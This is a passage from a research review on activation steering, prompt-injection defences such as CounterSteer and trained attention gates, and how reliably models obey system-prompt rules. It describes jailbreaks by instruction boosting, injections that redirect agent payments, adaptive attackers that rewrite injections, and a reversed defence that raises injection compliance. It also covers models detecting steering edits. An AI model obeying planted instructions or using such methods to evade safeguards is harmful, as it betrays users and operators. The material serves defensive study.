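With one instruction rule, three competing rules and eᴮ = 5, the factor is (5 + 3)/4 = 2. The same formula explains the main side effect. A large boost can make the model follow its instruction and neglect the user's question, because the question is among the competing rules.

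On Llama-3-8B, boosting raised success at adopting a persona from 86.0% to 92.5% and at expressing an emotion from 69.3% to 88.0%, compared with the instruction alone. It made no difference on factual questions. Boosted replies stayed relevant and mostly fluent, whereas steering vectors made the model incoherent at higher strengths. SpotLight, an earlier method that guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention, could make the model ignore the user's question. When a user asked a model instructed to be sad how it defined art, a strongly steered version wrote about its sadness instead of answering.

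In most of these tasks nobody was trying to override the instruction, so they provide little evidence about a hierarchy. The jailbreak tasks are an exception because the instruction to comply conflicted with the model's safety training. The instruction alone never succeeded, but with boosting the success rate was 59.4%. Guardieiro and colleagues thus made an instruction stronger than the trained behaviour that should have overruled it. A random steering vector succeeded more often, at 82.5%, which fits the earlier evidence that heavy noise can break refusal. InstABoost increases the influence of any text it is applied to, so it helps a hierarchy only if that text should have priority.

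### Weakening instructions in tool results

Tool results are an easier case because they have no authority of their own under the *Model Spec*. An operator can try to weaken every instruction in them without working out which one conflicts with the system prompt. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) takes this approach with AI agents, which are models that read emails or web pages and then act through software tools.

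Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, began with pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the model followed an instruction planted in a tool result. The difference between the two groups' mean activations gave a candidate direction. Each candidate then had to pass a causal test on new episodes: subtracting it had to make the model follow fewer planted instructions, and adding it had to make the model follow more, without stopping the model from acting. One direction separated attacks from other text very well but failed the test. The attack success rate was 29.9% with steering and 30.3% without, so the direction reflected the model's decision but didn't cause it.

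The chosen direction d is then subtracted from the activations of every token in a tool result while the model reads the prompt. The edit also restores the activation's original length:

h′ = ‖h‖ (h − αd) / ‖h − αd‖.

For example, if h = (3,1) and αd = (2,0), subtracting αd from h gives (1,1), and rescaling the result to h's original length gives about (2.24, 2.24). The activation now points less towards d but has the same length as before. CounterSteer does not edit the system prompt, the user's message or the text the model writes. It also doesn't rely on a detector to switch it on, so an attacker can't keep it off by disguising an injection as harmless text.

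Russinovich tested five open-weight models on 180 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks while exposed to planted instructions meant to divert them. The last column shows the harmless tasks each model completed with the defence, as a share of those it completed without it.

| Model | Compromised without defence | Compromised with CounterSteer | Harmless tasks retained |
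|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

Steering can hurt performance more when the model has to reason about the edited text itself. When test questions were placed inside a tool result, gpt-oss-20b scored 10.8 points lower on multiple-choice questions and 15.2 points lower on an instruction-following test, but no lower on school mathematics. Two random directions of matching size reduced the number of completed AgentDojo tasks even more than the chosen direction did, so much of the loss probably comes from disturbing the activations in any direction. The protection seems to depend more on which direction is used. In a separate set of attacks, 2.6% succeeded with the chosen direction and 19.1% with random ones, though with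 only six random draws the difference was not statistically significant.

Reversing the sign of CounterSteer's edit on Llama-3.1-8B raised the share of planted instructions the model followed from 13.5% to 55.8%.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Russinovich also tried to defeat CounterSteer with an automated attacker that rewrote each injection up to six times against the defended agent. It succeeded 17.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 67.3% without the defence, and 18.8% of the time on Qwen3-30B, compared with 73.0%. On gpt-oss-20b, rewriting added less than three percentage points to the success rate of the initial texts. An attacker who knew the exact vector and could optimise text against it compromised 2 of 52 episodes.

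Russinovich tested whether text can cancel the edit by lengthening activations. CounterSteer subtracts a vector of fixed size, so it turns a long activation less than a short one. In the toy example, an activation twice as long, (6,2), would become (4,2) before rescaling and would still point mostly along d. A 25% increase in effective length was enough to restore some attacks, but the best text lengthened the activations by only about 1%. This supports the claim that users have poor control over activations, at least over their length. Russinovich did not test text optimised to have only a small component along d before the edit.

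The defence did much worse when attackers tried to change a detail of a legitimate action, such as the account that receives a payment, than when they tried to make the agent do something new. A search over different wordings found a successful attack in 13 of 18 attempts to change a detail, compared with 3 of 18 attempts to make the agent call a different tool. SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model, let through only 1 of the 18.

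Russinovich traced this failure with linear probes. On the planted text, the probes barely predicted whether the model would adopt the attacker's detail, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.82 to 0.90 when the model wrote the detail into its action. By then, the model had often copied the planted sentence into its reasoning, which CounterSteer does not edit. Steering the model as it wrote made no detectable difference, with 4 of 65 attacks succeeding instead of 5. An edit confined to tool results therefore misses some decisions the model makes later.

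*Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* (2026), a workshop paper, also reports an internal signal that distinguishes whether a model is carrying out the original task or an injected one. The signal generalised to other models and injection templates, and a one-dimensional steering vector derived from it significantly reduced successful overwrites while preserving general instruction following. This makes it less likely that the direction in CounterSteer is specific to one set of attacks. However, the signal may still fail against an attacker who searches for new templates.

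### Learning how much attention untrusted text receives

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) used training to set how each attention head treats untrusted text. Their method gives every head a small set of gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that scale its attention to trusted tokens, untrusted tokens and formatting markers. The model's original weights stay fixed. For gpt-oss-20b they trained 18,432 numbers, compared with 38 million for SecAlign. The training data were pairs of replies in which the better one followed the user and the worse one followed an injection. The gates are a trained addition to the model, not a steering vector, but both methods rely on the idea that an operator can control how information flows from each source.

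To attack the gates, the researchers trained language models to rewrite injections until they worked. On gpt-oss-20b, the strongest attacker against each version succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. On Llama-3.3-70B the rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. On both models, the strongest attacker against the gates had been trained against SecAlign. The attacker trained against the gates probably had little to learn from because it succeeded so rarely, so a better training method might produce higher rates. An attack with access to the model's internals reached 50% success against the gates on gpt-oss-20b, but needed about three times as much compute as it did against SecAlign or the undefended model.

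The gates barely changed accuracy on ordinary question-answering tests, but they lowered performance on some agent tasks. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, Llama-3.3-70B completed 33.7% without the gates and 18.3% with them. The gates also made gpt-oss-20b less likely to warn users about injections in emails it summarised, with warnings falling from 11.0% of injections to 3.1%. Training had reduced most heads' attention to untrusted text but increased it in a minority. With only the gates for that minority switched on, the model warned about 28.2% of the injections, which suggests that resisting an injection and noticing it depend on partly different heads.

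These defences against injected tool instructions have been tested against much tougher attackers than V-Steer has. But they protect only the lowest boundary in the hierarchy, the one between instructions and data. A user who demands capital letters is a legitimate source of instructions, so neither CounterSteer nor the gates, as tested, would do anything about the demand.

### Knowing which text to weaken

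An obvious objection is that none of these edits can work until someone marks the untrusted text. If the operator already knows which instruction the model should ignore, the hard part of the problem may seem solved.

For tool results, the objection is fairly weak. The software that runs an agent inserts the tool's output into the prompt, so it can mark where that output begins and ends. The model may still follow an instruction in text known to be untrusted, and the defence addresses that failure. But the marking can miss untrusted text. If a user copies a paragraph from a hostile web page into a message, CounterSteer treats the paragraph as the user's own words.

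The objection is stronger for conflicts between the system prompt and the user. The chat format shows who wrote each message, but a single user message may contain both a forbidden demand and a legitimate question. In their main formatting tests, Zeng and colleagues located the exact words of the two rules by matching text they already had. An operator does not have a list of such text to match against in real conversations.

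They tried several substitutes for exact marking of the conflicting words. Treating the entire system prompt as privileged and the entire user message as suspect worked almost as well on the formatting conflicts, with 82.9% obedience on Llama-3.1-8B. On IHEval's task-execution conflicts it scored 10.0%, against 40.3% for exact marking, probably because it also weakened material the model needed for the task. Finding the conflicting words automatically from the pattern of attention gave only 34.2% on the formatting conflicts. Using a second language model to pick out the conflicting words worked nearly as well as exact marking when that model had one worked example, but it requires an extra model call, and a hostile user could try to mislead the second model too.

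The source of an instruction also does not always determine whether the model should ignore it. Shilov and colleagues give the example of installing a software package, where the user may want the agent to follow instructions from an outside page. In 36 of Russinovich's 180 AgentDojo cases, the user asked the agent to act on instructions in a document or message. Every attack that still succeeded against gpt-oss-20b with CounterSteer came from these cases, because the user had given the document authority and the edit could not distinguish the instructions the user meant from the others in it.

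## The view that steering tests say little about deployed models

Customers of the chatbot that must avoid capital letters can only type messages and read the replies. Sceptics accept that subtracting a vector can make the model write in capitals, but they doubt that this shows the company much about what its customers could do. They point out that anyone able to edit activations has simpler ways to remove a rule, and that text alone has often been enough to make a model ignore one. The test may also mislead if models can notice the edit.

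### What an attacker with access gains

The access argument is strongest when the host is dishonest. A host that wanted to drop the rule against capitals could delete it from the system prompt before the model reads the prompt. This takes almost no work and doesn't require finding a steering vector. Whether the host deleted the rule or steered the model, the company that wrote the prompt would see a chatbot writing in capitals.

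A supplier of modified weights cannot delete the rule from the system prompt, because the buyer writes that prompt later. But the supplier can fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even by accident. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B to report when someone had steered it, a skill unrelated to harmful requests. They mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the model's other abilities, but without any steering, the trained model still complied with 23% of a sample of harmful requests, compared with 1% before training. A supplier who trained a model specifically to ignore system prompts could probably make it ignore them quite thoroughly.

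Steering may still take fewer resources, because an edit like that of Arditi and colleagues needs no training run. This makes tampering easier but hardly makes a new kind possible. Wang and Shu describe an attacker who publishes an altered model for others to use, but this is a scenario, not a reported incident. The sceptics seem to be right about deliberate attacks by people who hold the weights.

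Accidents are different, because some customers can steer a model but not retrain it. Korznikov and colleagues reproduced their "brand identity" failure through a public service of this kind. Goodfire has offered a related interface, Ember, which McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* to search Llama-3.3-70B for internal features that distinguish relevant from irrelevant answers. A business might steer its chatbot towards a friendlier tone and thereby weaken a rule in its own system prompt. Its ability to delete that rule is irrelevant, because it wanted to keep it.

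The access argument also assumes that a steering test imitates an attack. Che and colleagues instead meant such tests to estimate what undiscovered prompts might do. That use depends on prompts and edits having similar effects inside the model, so a proof that prompts cannot produce the same internal states as steering counts against it.

### How often plain text defeats the hierarchy

Instruction following can also be tested with text alone, which requires no special access to the model. In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory rules, such as English against French, or at least 300 words against fewer than 50. They put one rule in the system message, and the task and the opposing rule in the user's message. They tested each pair both ways round, which gave 1,200 conflicts, and repeated them all with longer, more realistic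 wording. Programs then checked which rule each reply satisfied.

The six models followed a single rule 75% to 91% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When two rules conflicted, the share of replies that satisfied only the system message's rule ranged from 9.6% for Qwen2.5-7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini, averaged over several prompt layouts. Larger models were not reliably better. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 16.4%, compared with 10.1% for the 8B version, but GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini. In the simplest layout, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.8%, which is the baseline for V-Steer's gains.

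A low score does not always mean that the user won. A reply that mixed capitals and lowercase satisfied neither rule and counted as a failure. Geng and colleagues therefore also calculated a priority adherence ratio,

R₁ / (R₁ + R₂),

where R₁ is the share of replies that satisfied only the system message's rule and R₂ the share that satisfied only the user's. GPT-4o pointed out the contradiction in 12% of its replies, and among those R₁ was 47.9% and R₂ was 0.7%. The ratio is 0.99, so in these replies GPT-4o almost never sided with the user, although it satisfied neither rule about half the time. For Llama-3.1-70B the corresponding shares were 30.7% and 37.7%, which gives a ratio of 0.45.

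The experiment also complicates the capitals example, because all the models preferred lowercase to capitals when neither rule had priority. A system prompt that forbids capitals therefore matches what the model already tends to do, and a fair test would also include a system prompt that demands capitals.

Geng and colleagues then tested three models with both rules in the user's message. They attributed the rules to sources of different standing: a chief executive and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or most experts and a minority.

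| Model | System rule over user rule | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 34.2% | 38.1% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 61.5% |

The researchers conclude that models defer more reliably to social authority, which models have absorbed from ordinary text, than to the system role. Qwen's scores don't establish this. Each pair of rules also appeared with the ranks swapped, so a model that ignored rank and always satisfied exactly one rule would score 50%. All of Qwen's scores are below that. Its score of 10.1% suggests that it strongly prefers whichever rule accompanies the task in the user's message. Moving both rules into that message would remove the other rule's disadvantage, whatever names the researchers attached to them. GPT-4o mini's scores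 are better evidence of deference because they are all above 50% in the social conditions.

Models also fail to follow system prompt rules when no user message conflicts with them. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between 1 and 20 if-then rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game, each requiring particular text in a particular situation. The user messages triggered the rules but contained no hostile wording or conflicting requests. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models did reasonably well with a few rules, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew. The real system prompts they collected from two public chatbot platforms contained about five such rules on average.

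A steering experiment needs to measure how often the unedited model breaks the rule. If that model already breaks it in half of its replies, an edit that raises the rate to 60% shows little about the instruction hierarchy.

### What newer models do better

The commercial models in these two studies are now out of date. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, including GPT-4o and many newer models, on 2,323 conflicts, running each five times. The conflicts are either user challenges to a rule in the system prompt or tool results containing an instruction that conflicts with the user's task. The table shows the share of conflicts in which each selected model followed the higher-ranking instruction.

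| Model | System over user | User over tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT 5.4, no reasoning | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| GPT 5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

GPT-4o averaged 40.8% in *Control Illusion* but scores 85.7% on the newer test, so comparing the first figure with GPT 5.4's 98.3% there would overstate progress. The newer test is more lenient in some respects. A refusal can count as a pass when the system prompt forbids something, and many of the system prompts tell the model to ignore attempts to override them. When McCauley and colleagues compared matching conflicts, average obedience was 93.2% with such wording and 78.3% without it. On the newer test, GPT 5.4 improves on GPT-4o by about 13 points when the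 conflicting instruction comes from a user and 36 points when it comes from a tool result. A good part of the second gain comes from reasoning before answering, which helped Gemma 4 31B by about as much.

Formatting was the weakest category against tool results, with average obedience of 49.8%. Each of its six kinds of test, one of which concerned capital letters, averaged between 46% and 57%. By contrast, models withheld the details of another customer's support ticket 86.8% of the time. McCauley and colleagues cannot rule out that developers trained their models mainly against harmful actions. If so, tests with harmless formatting rules may understate how well a model resists more dangerous instructions from tools.

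Newer models still differ in whether they rank system and user instructions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes conflicts between the two in eight models. Some gave priority to the system message, some gave priority to the user's message, and for others it made no difference which message an instruction came from. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the advantage of the system message grew with model size.

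More recent figures exist for OpenAI's models. Prompt injection is among the safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The second figure is less reassuring for an agent that reads many hostile pages. If each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of 24 succeeded would be

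1 − 0.9713²⁴ ≈ 0.50.

High scores on a fixed test are also weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who keeps rewriting the message. *IH-Benchmark* generates its conflicts from templates and gives the user a single turn. Russinovich and Shilov and colleagues used attackers that rewrite their messages, which is a tougher test.

The argument from text is now weaker for the best commercial models, but it still applies to many open-weight ones. In McCauley and colleagues' results, open-weight models averaged 78.6% against users and 55.5% against tool results, while closed models averaged 88.7% and 79.3%. Outsiders can steer only open-weight models, and much of the steering research uses old models. An edit that makes Llama-3.1-8B ignore its system prompt is weak evidence about GPT 5.4, because Llama often ignores its system prompt anyway. Gemma 4 31B would be a better subject, since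 its weights are public and it mostly follows the instruction hierarchy.

### Whether models notice the edit

A steering test assumes that the model processes edited activations much as it would process activations produced by ordinary text. If the model can detect the edit, its behaviour may partly be a response to the test. This would not matter to an attacker, but it might matter to a developer, for example one who steers a model to find out how it behaves when it does not suspect a test.

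In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with vectors for concepts such as love and bread while it processed the first part of a fixed conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The conversation's text was identical with and without steering, so the only trace of the injection was in the model's stored computations. When the prompt included no further explanation, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% otherwise. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier internal states, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

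The activations contained a much clearer signal than the answers did. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% at around layer 60 of 64 and then fell sharply. The activations also carried information about which concept the researchers had injected. For nine equally likely concepts, perfect identification would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, and the best prompt gave 1.66. The model identified "programming" almost every time, but never "cats" or "bread".

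This may not amount to noticing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that the injected concept may have persisted without the model recognising it as an intrusion. They cite work by Singh and colleagues in which models could not reliably tell an edit to their activations from a matching change to their input. The results also depend heavily on the prompt. The document that helped Qwen lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

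People who hold this view cite a result reported by Macar and colleagues: ablating refusal directions in Gemma 3 27B raised detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. An edit meant to remove refusal may therefore also change how a model answers questions about its own internals.

Fine-tuning can make detection far more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa argue that for an edit αv, with α positive, detectability should depend on

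α √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where Σ describes how activations normally vary. Suppose v has length one, and the component along v normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of everything else. An edit of strength 2 then shifts it by four standard deviations, which is easy to spot. If the standard deviation is 2, the same edit is a shift of only one and easy to miss.

Researchers trained seven models to report injected concepts. After training, Qwen2.5-32B detected 95.5% of injections of concepts absent from the training, up from 7.9%, with no false alarms. However, Gemma 2 9B detected vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those in its training but missed nearly all vectors computed by methods that gave different directions. The vectors also added concepts, such as London, to the activations, so a model trained this way might not notice the removal of a rule.

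Fonseca Rivera and Africa used vectors to steer five models toward particular wrong answers to factual questions. In all five, the steering succeeded more often after the models were trained to detect it, by 4 to 25 points. One reason is that strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. In a steering test, a model's ability to report an edit is therefore a poor guide to whether the edit will work.

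### Models that recover during a reply

A model can also resist steering by correcting itself as it writes. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering every word of the reply towards an unrelated concept. When steered towards body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. The steering was still active during this second attempt, which included an irrelevant reference to optics.

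Recovery of this kind was rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted explicitly in 7.4% of its replies and improved in 3.8%, while the four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 replies without steering contained a restart. Recovery was also limited to a narrow range of steering strengths, because weaker steering left little to correct and stronger steering made the text too repetitive for recovery. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised its share of successful recoveries to 14.8%.

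The model seems to detect that it has gone off topic mostly from the text itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening as if it had written it, the model corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those corrections worked. The text does not explain everything, since steered replies improved about twice as much after a natural correction as they did when the researchers supplied an on-topic opening of the same length. McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 internal features associated with correction, and switching them off reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%.

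A steered chatbot told by its system prompt to use lowercase might similarly write a sentence in capitals, then refer back to the prompt and return to lowercase. Experimenters should therefore examine the whole reply, not just its opening. However, going off-topic is easier to notice than breaking a formatting rule, and an edit that weakens the rule throughout the reply might also prevent the model from correcting itself.

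A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, predicts that this resistance will grow until more capable models recover from weak steering and become incoherent under strong steering, with no useful strength in between. In a small test, its author tried to make Gemma 3 models of different sizes call the caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The smaller models gave the wrong answer at some strengths, but the larger ones became incoherent before they did so. On two further questions, tried only on the three smaller models, the range of strengths that worked also narrowed as model size increased.

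This remains a prediction with little evidence behind it. The test used simple vectors and few questions, and it measured damage to other abilities with five short programming problems. The author suspects that false facts are especially hard to steer towards, perhaps because larger models store facts more redundantly. A commenter replied that steering methods could improve along with the models. Recent results on instructions do not show the same pattern. V-Steer restored more obedience in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 8-billion one, and CounterSteer stopped nearly all injections on Gemma 4 31B. However, both edits push the model towards what its developers trained it to do, which may be easier than pushing it the other way.

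## Whether following instructions has an internal direction

The refusal experiments suggest that a single direction might control whether a model follows instructions, just as one seems to control whether it refuses. Ablating that direction would weaken the rule against capital letters and every other rule in the prompt at once, even if the person doing it didn't know the rules. This would be strong evidence that trained obedience is easy to remove. But it would be little use to a defender, because the system prompt's rule and the user's demand are both instructions, so editing a general obedience direction would strengthen or weaken both.

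If each rule has its own representation, an attacker needs a separate vector for every rule, and a defender could weaken the effect of a user's demand for capitals without affecting the rest of the message. However, a rule's vector may represent only the kind of output the rule asks for. If the rule asks for lowercase, subtracting such a vector would make the model write in capitals whether or not it had been given the rule, and sceptics could fairly say that the experiment did not test obedience.

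### A direction that predicts success

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, looked for a general direction for instruction following. They took five kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as including certain keywords, avoiding them, or ending with a given sentence, and combined each kind with the same 100 tasks. They gave these prompts to four open models and trained a linear probe to predict, from a single activation, whether the reply would follow the instruction.

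The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. On tasks it was not trained on, the probe scored between 0.74 and 0.88, depending on the model, using only the activation just before the reply began. Probing activations from the end of the reply worked about as well, but probing those from the middle worked little better than guessing.

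The probe did not transfer to new kinds of instruction. When Heo and colleagues trained it on four kinds and tested it on the fifth, its scores averaged between 0.50 and 0.56. They got similar results using all 25 kinds from IFEval, a standard benchmark. They infer that the models have no "global" instruction-following dimension.

The failure to transfer also casts some doubt on the first result. Some kinds of instruction are easier than others (Phi-3-mini never broke the rules about how often to use a keyword), and the test on new tasks seems to pool all the kinds. A probe could therefore score well just by recognising the kind of instruction. Suppose a model follows one kind 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, with equally many prompts of each. A probe that recognised the kind and nothing else would score

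(0.9/1.4)(0.5/0.6) + ½ [(0.9/1.4)(0.1/0.6) + (0.5/1.4)(0.5/0.6)] ≈ 0.74.

The first term covers pairs where the success came from the easier kind and the failure from the harder one. The bracket covers pairs of the same kind, which count half because the probe cannot rank them. Such a probe would drop to 0.5 on any single new kind, which is roughly what happened. Scoring each kind separately would show how much of the result this explains.

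Heo and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects behaviour. They added it, scaled by a steering factor, to the last layer's activation before the reply began. The table shows how often each model followed its instruction.

| Model | Unedited | Random direction | Probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57% | 55% | 59% |
| Llama-2-13B | 61% | 54% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 56% | 64% |
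| Phi-3-mini | 71% | 63% | 74% |

The gains are only two to six points, even though the researchers tuned the steering factor for each model and kind of instruction. They also trained the direction on the same prompts they tested it on, though a version with separate test prompts did only slightly worse. They steered models only towards following instructions, and didn't test whether steering the other way would make a model disregard them.

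It is also unclear what the direction represents. Heo and colleagues took 20 prompts that forbade certain keywords and changed them in three ways: giving the model a more familiar task, making the instruction easier, or rewording the prompt without changing its meaning. They measured how closely the shift in activations from each change lined up with the probe's direction. Rewording lined up best in the two Llama-2 models, the only ones they checked. The direction may therefore track how well a prompt's wording suits the model. If so, moving the activations along it would be more like rephrasing a request than making the model more or less obedient.

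### Vectors for single instructions

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, computed a separate vector for each instruction. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the instruction was present, and took the difference in means at the last token of the prompt. For formatting instructions, they did not add a fixed amount of the resulting direction v. Their edit sets the activation's extent along v to z, its average on prompts that contain the instruction:

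h′ = h + (z − h·v)v.

In the earlier toy example, v was (1,0) and the average activation with the rule was (2.5,1), so z = 2.5. The edit changes an activation of (0.5,1), from a prompt without the rule, to (2.5,1). It also changes (3,1), which is already past the average along v, to (2.5,1). The edit therefore cannot overshoot the way adding a fixed vector can.

Stolfo and colleagues tested four models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. When the prompt did not mention the desired format, about 10% of replies used it anyway, and steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt contained the instruction, the models followed it 60% to 90% of the time, and steering helped noticeably in two of the four. Writing in lowercase was among the formats that improved most in Phi-3. Ending with a specified sentence was harder to steer, probably because each prompt required a different sentence and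 the steering vector averaged over them.

The researchers computed one vector for brevity instead of one for each possible length limit. Phi-3 wrote a film plot in 324 words without steering and in 23 words at the highest steering strength shown. The vector also helped the model keep to explicit limits of one to five sentences.

Rules about particular words needed a separate vector for each word, which took only 20 examples to compute. Vectors computed from instructions to avoid a word made that word more likely. The researchers discovered this by converting the vectors into scores for each token in the vocabulary, and they switched to subtracting the vector for including the word. A model told not to use the word "step" wrote "these steps" without steering and "this comprehensive guide" with it.

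These results suggest that many instructions have their own representations, and that two vectors can be combined. Steering Phi-3 towards lowercase and away from a keyword at the same time, at different layers, improved its performance on both. But the vectors also work when the prompt contains no instruction, so they don't necessarily act through the mechanism the model uses to follow instructions. The vector for capitals mainly raises the scores of all-capital tokens such as "FOR" and "AND". Vectors from the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 also improved formatting in the base versions, which had not been through that training. This suggests that the vectors act on something other than learned instruction following, most likely the model's representation of the output.

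The experiment on avoiding words supports this reading. Subtracting a word's vector made the word rarer both when the prompt included a rule against using it and when the prompt didn't mention it. An edit that acted only on the rule would have had no effect in the second case, because there was no rule.

### Instructions as combinations of features

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, used a sparse autoencoder to find which features make up an instruction. They wrote instructions to translate, summarise or include a keyword, each in six ways across four languages, so that the result would not depend on one wording. They picked the features that most often switched on when they added the instruction to a text, and steered the model with several of them together.

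For translation into French, adding the most responsive feature alone never produced a translation. Adding fewer than five features did almost nothing, 15 worked best, and more than 15 made the results worse. With 15, the model fully carried out the instruction about 25% of the time, and at least partly about 70% of the time. The standard for partial success was loose, since one reply that met it mentioned a French translation and then continued in garbled English.

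He and colleagues conclude that a single concept cannot represent an instruction. This may be true of the autoencoder's features, but it doesn't rule out a single direction. Their edit is

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₁₅v₁₅,

and each strength αᵢ is a constant, the feature's average activation. The fifteen terms therefore add up to one fixed vector, the same for every prompt. As He and colleagues note, sparse autoencoders tend to split features too finely, so the 15 features may be fragments of one direction.

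SAIF's edit worked best at the last layer. One layer earlier, the share of replies that were at least partly successful fell from 64% to 33%, and in layers before that, steering mostly produced repetitive text. At the last layer the model has little left to compute except its choice of the next token, and the second most responsive feature there mainly raises the probability of words such as "French" and "Paris". SAIF may therefore be making French words more likely directly, without changing how the model processes the instruction.

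### Evidence about a shared mechanism

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, asked whether models follow all instructions through one mechanism. They used probes on three instruction-trained models across nine tasks and report "converging evidence against a universal mechanism". They think the models coordinate separate skills instead.

Models' behaviour gives a similar hint. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found that when a prompt contains many constraints, failures on different constraints are almost unrelated. The average correlation was 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two always fail together. Some of this correlation was mechanical, since a reply with the wrong number of sentences, for example, breaks every rule that depends on the sentence count.

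If a general tendency to obey rose and fell from one reply to the next, failures should cluster in the same replies. If they don't, that is evidence against a general direction that varies a lot in ordinary use. A direction that was strong in every reply wouldn't cause clusters, but ablating it could still weaken compliance with every rule. Heo and colleagues' probe would probably miss such a direction because it was designed to detect differences between successes and failures.

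### Conflicts over rank

None of these experiments included anything that conflicted with the instruction. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), a workshop paper separate from the work on V-Steer, studied Llama-3.1-8B on an enlarged set of the conflicts from *Control Illusion*. Linear probes used the activation just before the reply to predict whether the model would satisfy the higher-ranking rule, the lower-ranking one or neither. They scored above 0.89 in every setting, and most of the improvement across layers came within about the first ten.

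That score is less impressive than it looks, because the three outcomes were not equally common and Zeng's way of averaging over them raises the score of a probe that simply favors the most common one. If the outcomes occurred 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, a probe that did not use the activations and always output those probabilities would score 0.80.

The probes for the three kinds of social conflict, such as executive against intern, all pointed in similar directions, but the probe for system against user was nearly perpendicular to all three. Llama therefore seems to have no single direction for "the higher-ranking source wins", so an edit that makes it respect seniority might not make it respect the system prompt.

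Zeng tested this by steering Llama, which deferred to majorities much more readily than to system prompts. Zeng subtracted the average activation for system–user conflicts from the average for majority–minority conflicts and added the difference during system–user conflicts, hoping the model would start treating the system prompt as it treats a majority. In one test, the model had to name the capital of China under two rules, one requiring fewer than five words and the other at least thirty. Stronger steering shortened the reply regardless of which rule came from the system prompt. In another test, the rules disagreed about how often to use the word "like", and steering made the model use it many times whether the system prompt or the user had asked for that.

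Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of an instruction's rank. A separate abstract of the work, also called *Who is In Charge?*, adds that steering boosted whichever instruction the model may already have been more likely to follow, and that random directions also raised compliance.

Strong steering may have damaged the text, which would also explain the printed examples. At the highest strength, the reply about China's capital was "I is a fascinating city known at the West." When the user asked for at least ten uses of "like" and the system prompt required fewer than two, the steered model used it 339 times, mostly by repeating one phrase. Text that is breaking down may become short or repetitive, and so satisfy one of the two rules by accident. Random directions also shortened the reply about China's capital in one arrangement of the rules, while in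 the other the reply stayed at about one word. Heo and colleagues had found the opposite effect, with random directions lowering compliance in all four of their models.

Such cases can be hard to score. In one, the system prompt called for French and the user for English, and the steered model wrote, in English, that it could only respond in French. The steering evidence is a few cases like this on one model, without success rates. It shows that this vector did not restore the system prompt's authority, but it is weak evidence for a general obedience direction.

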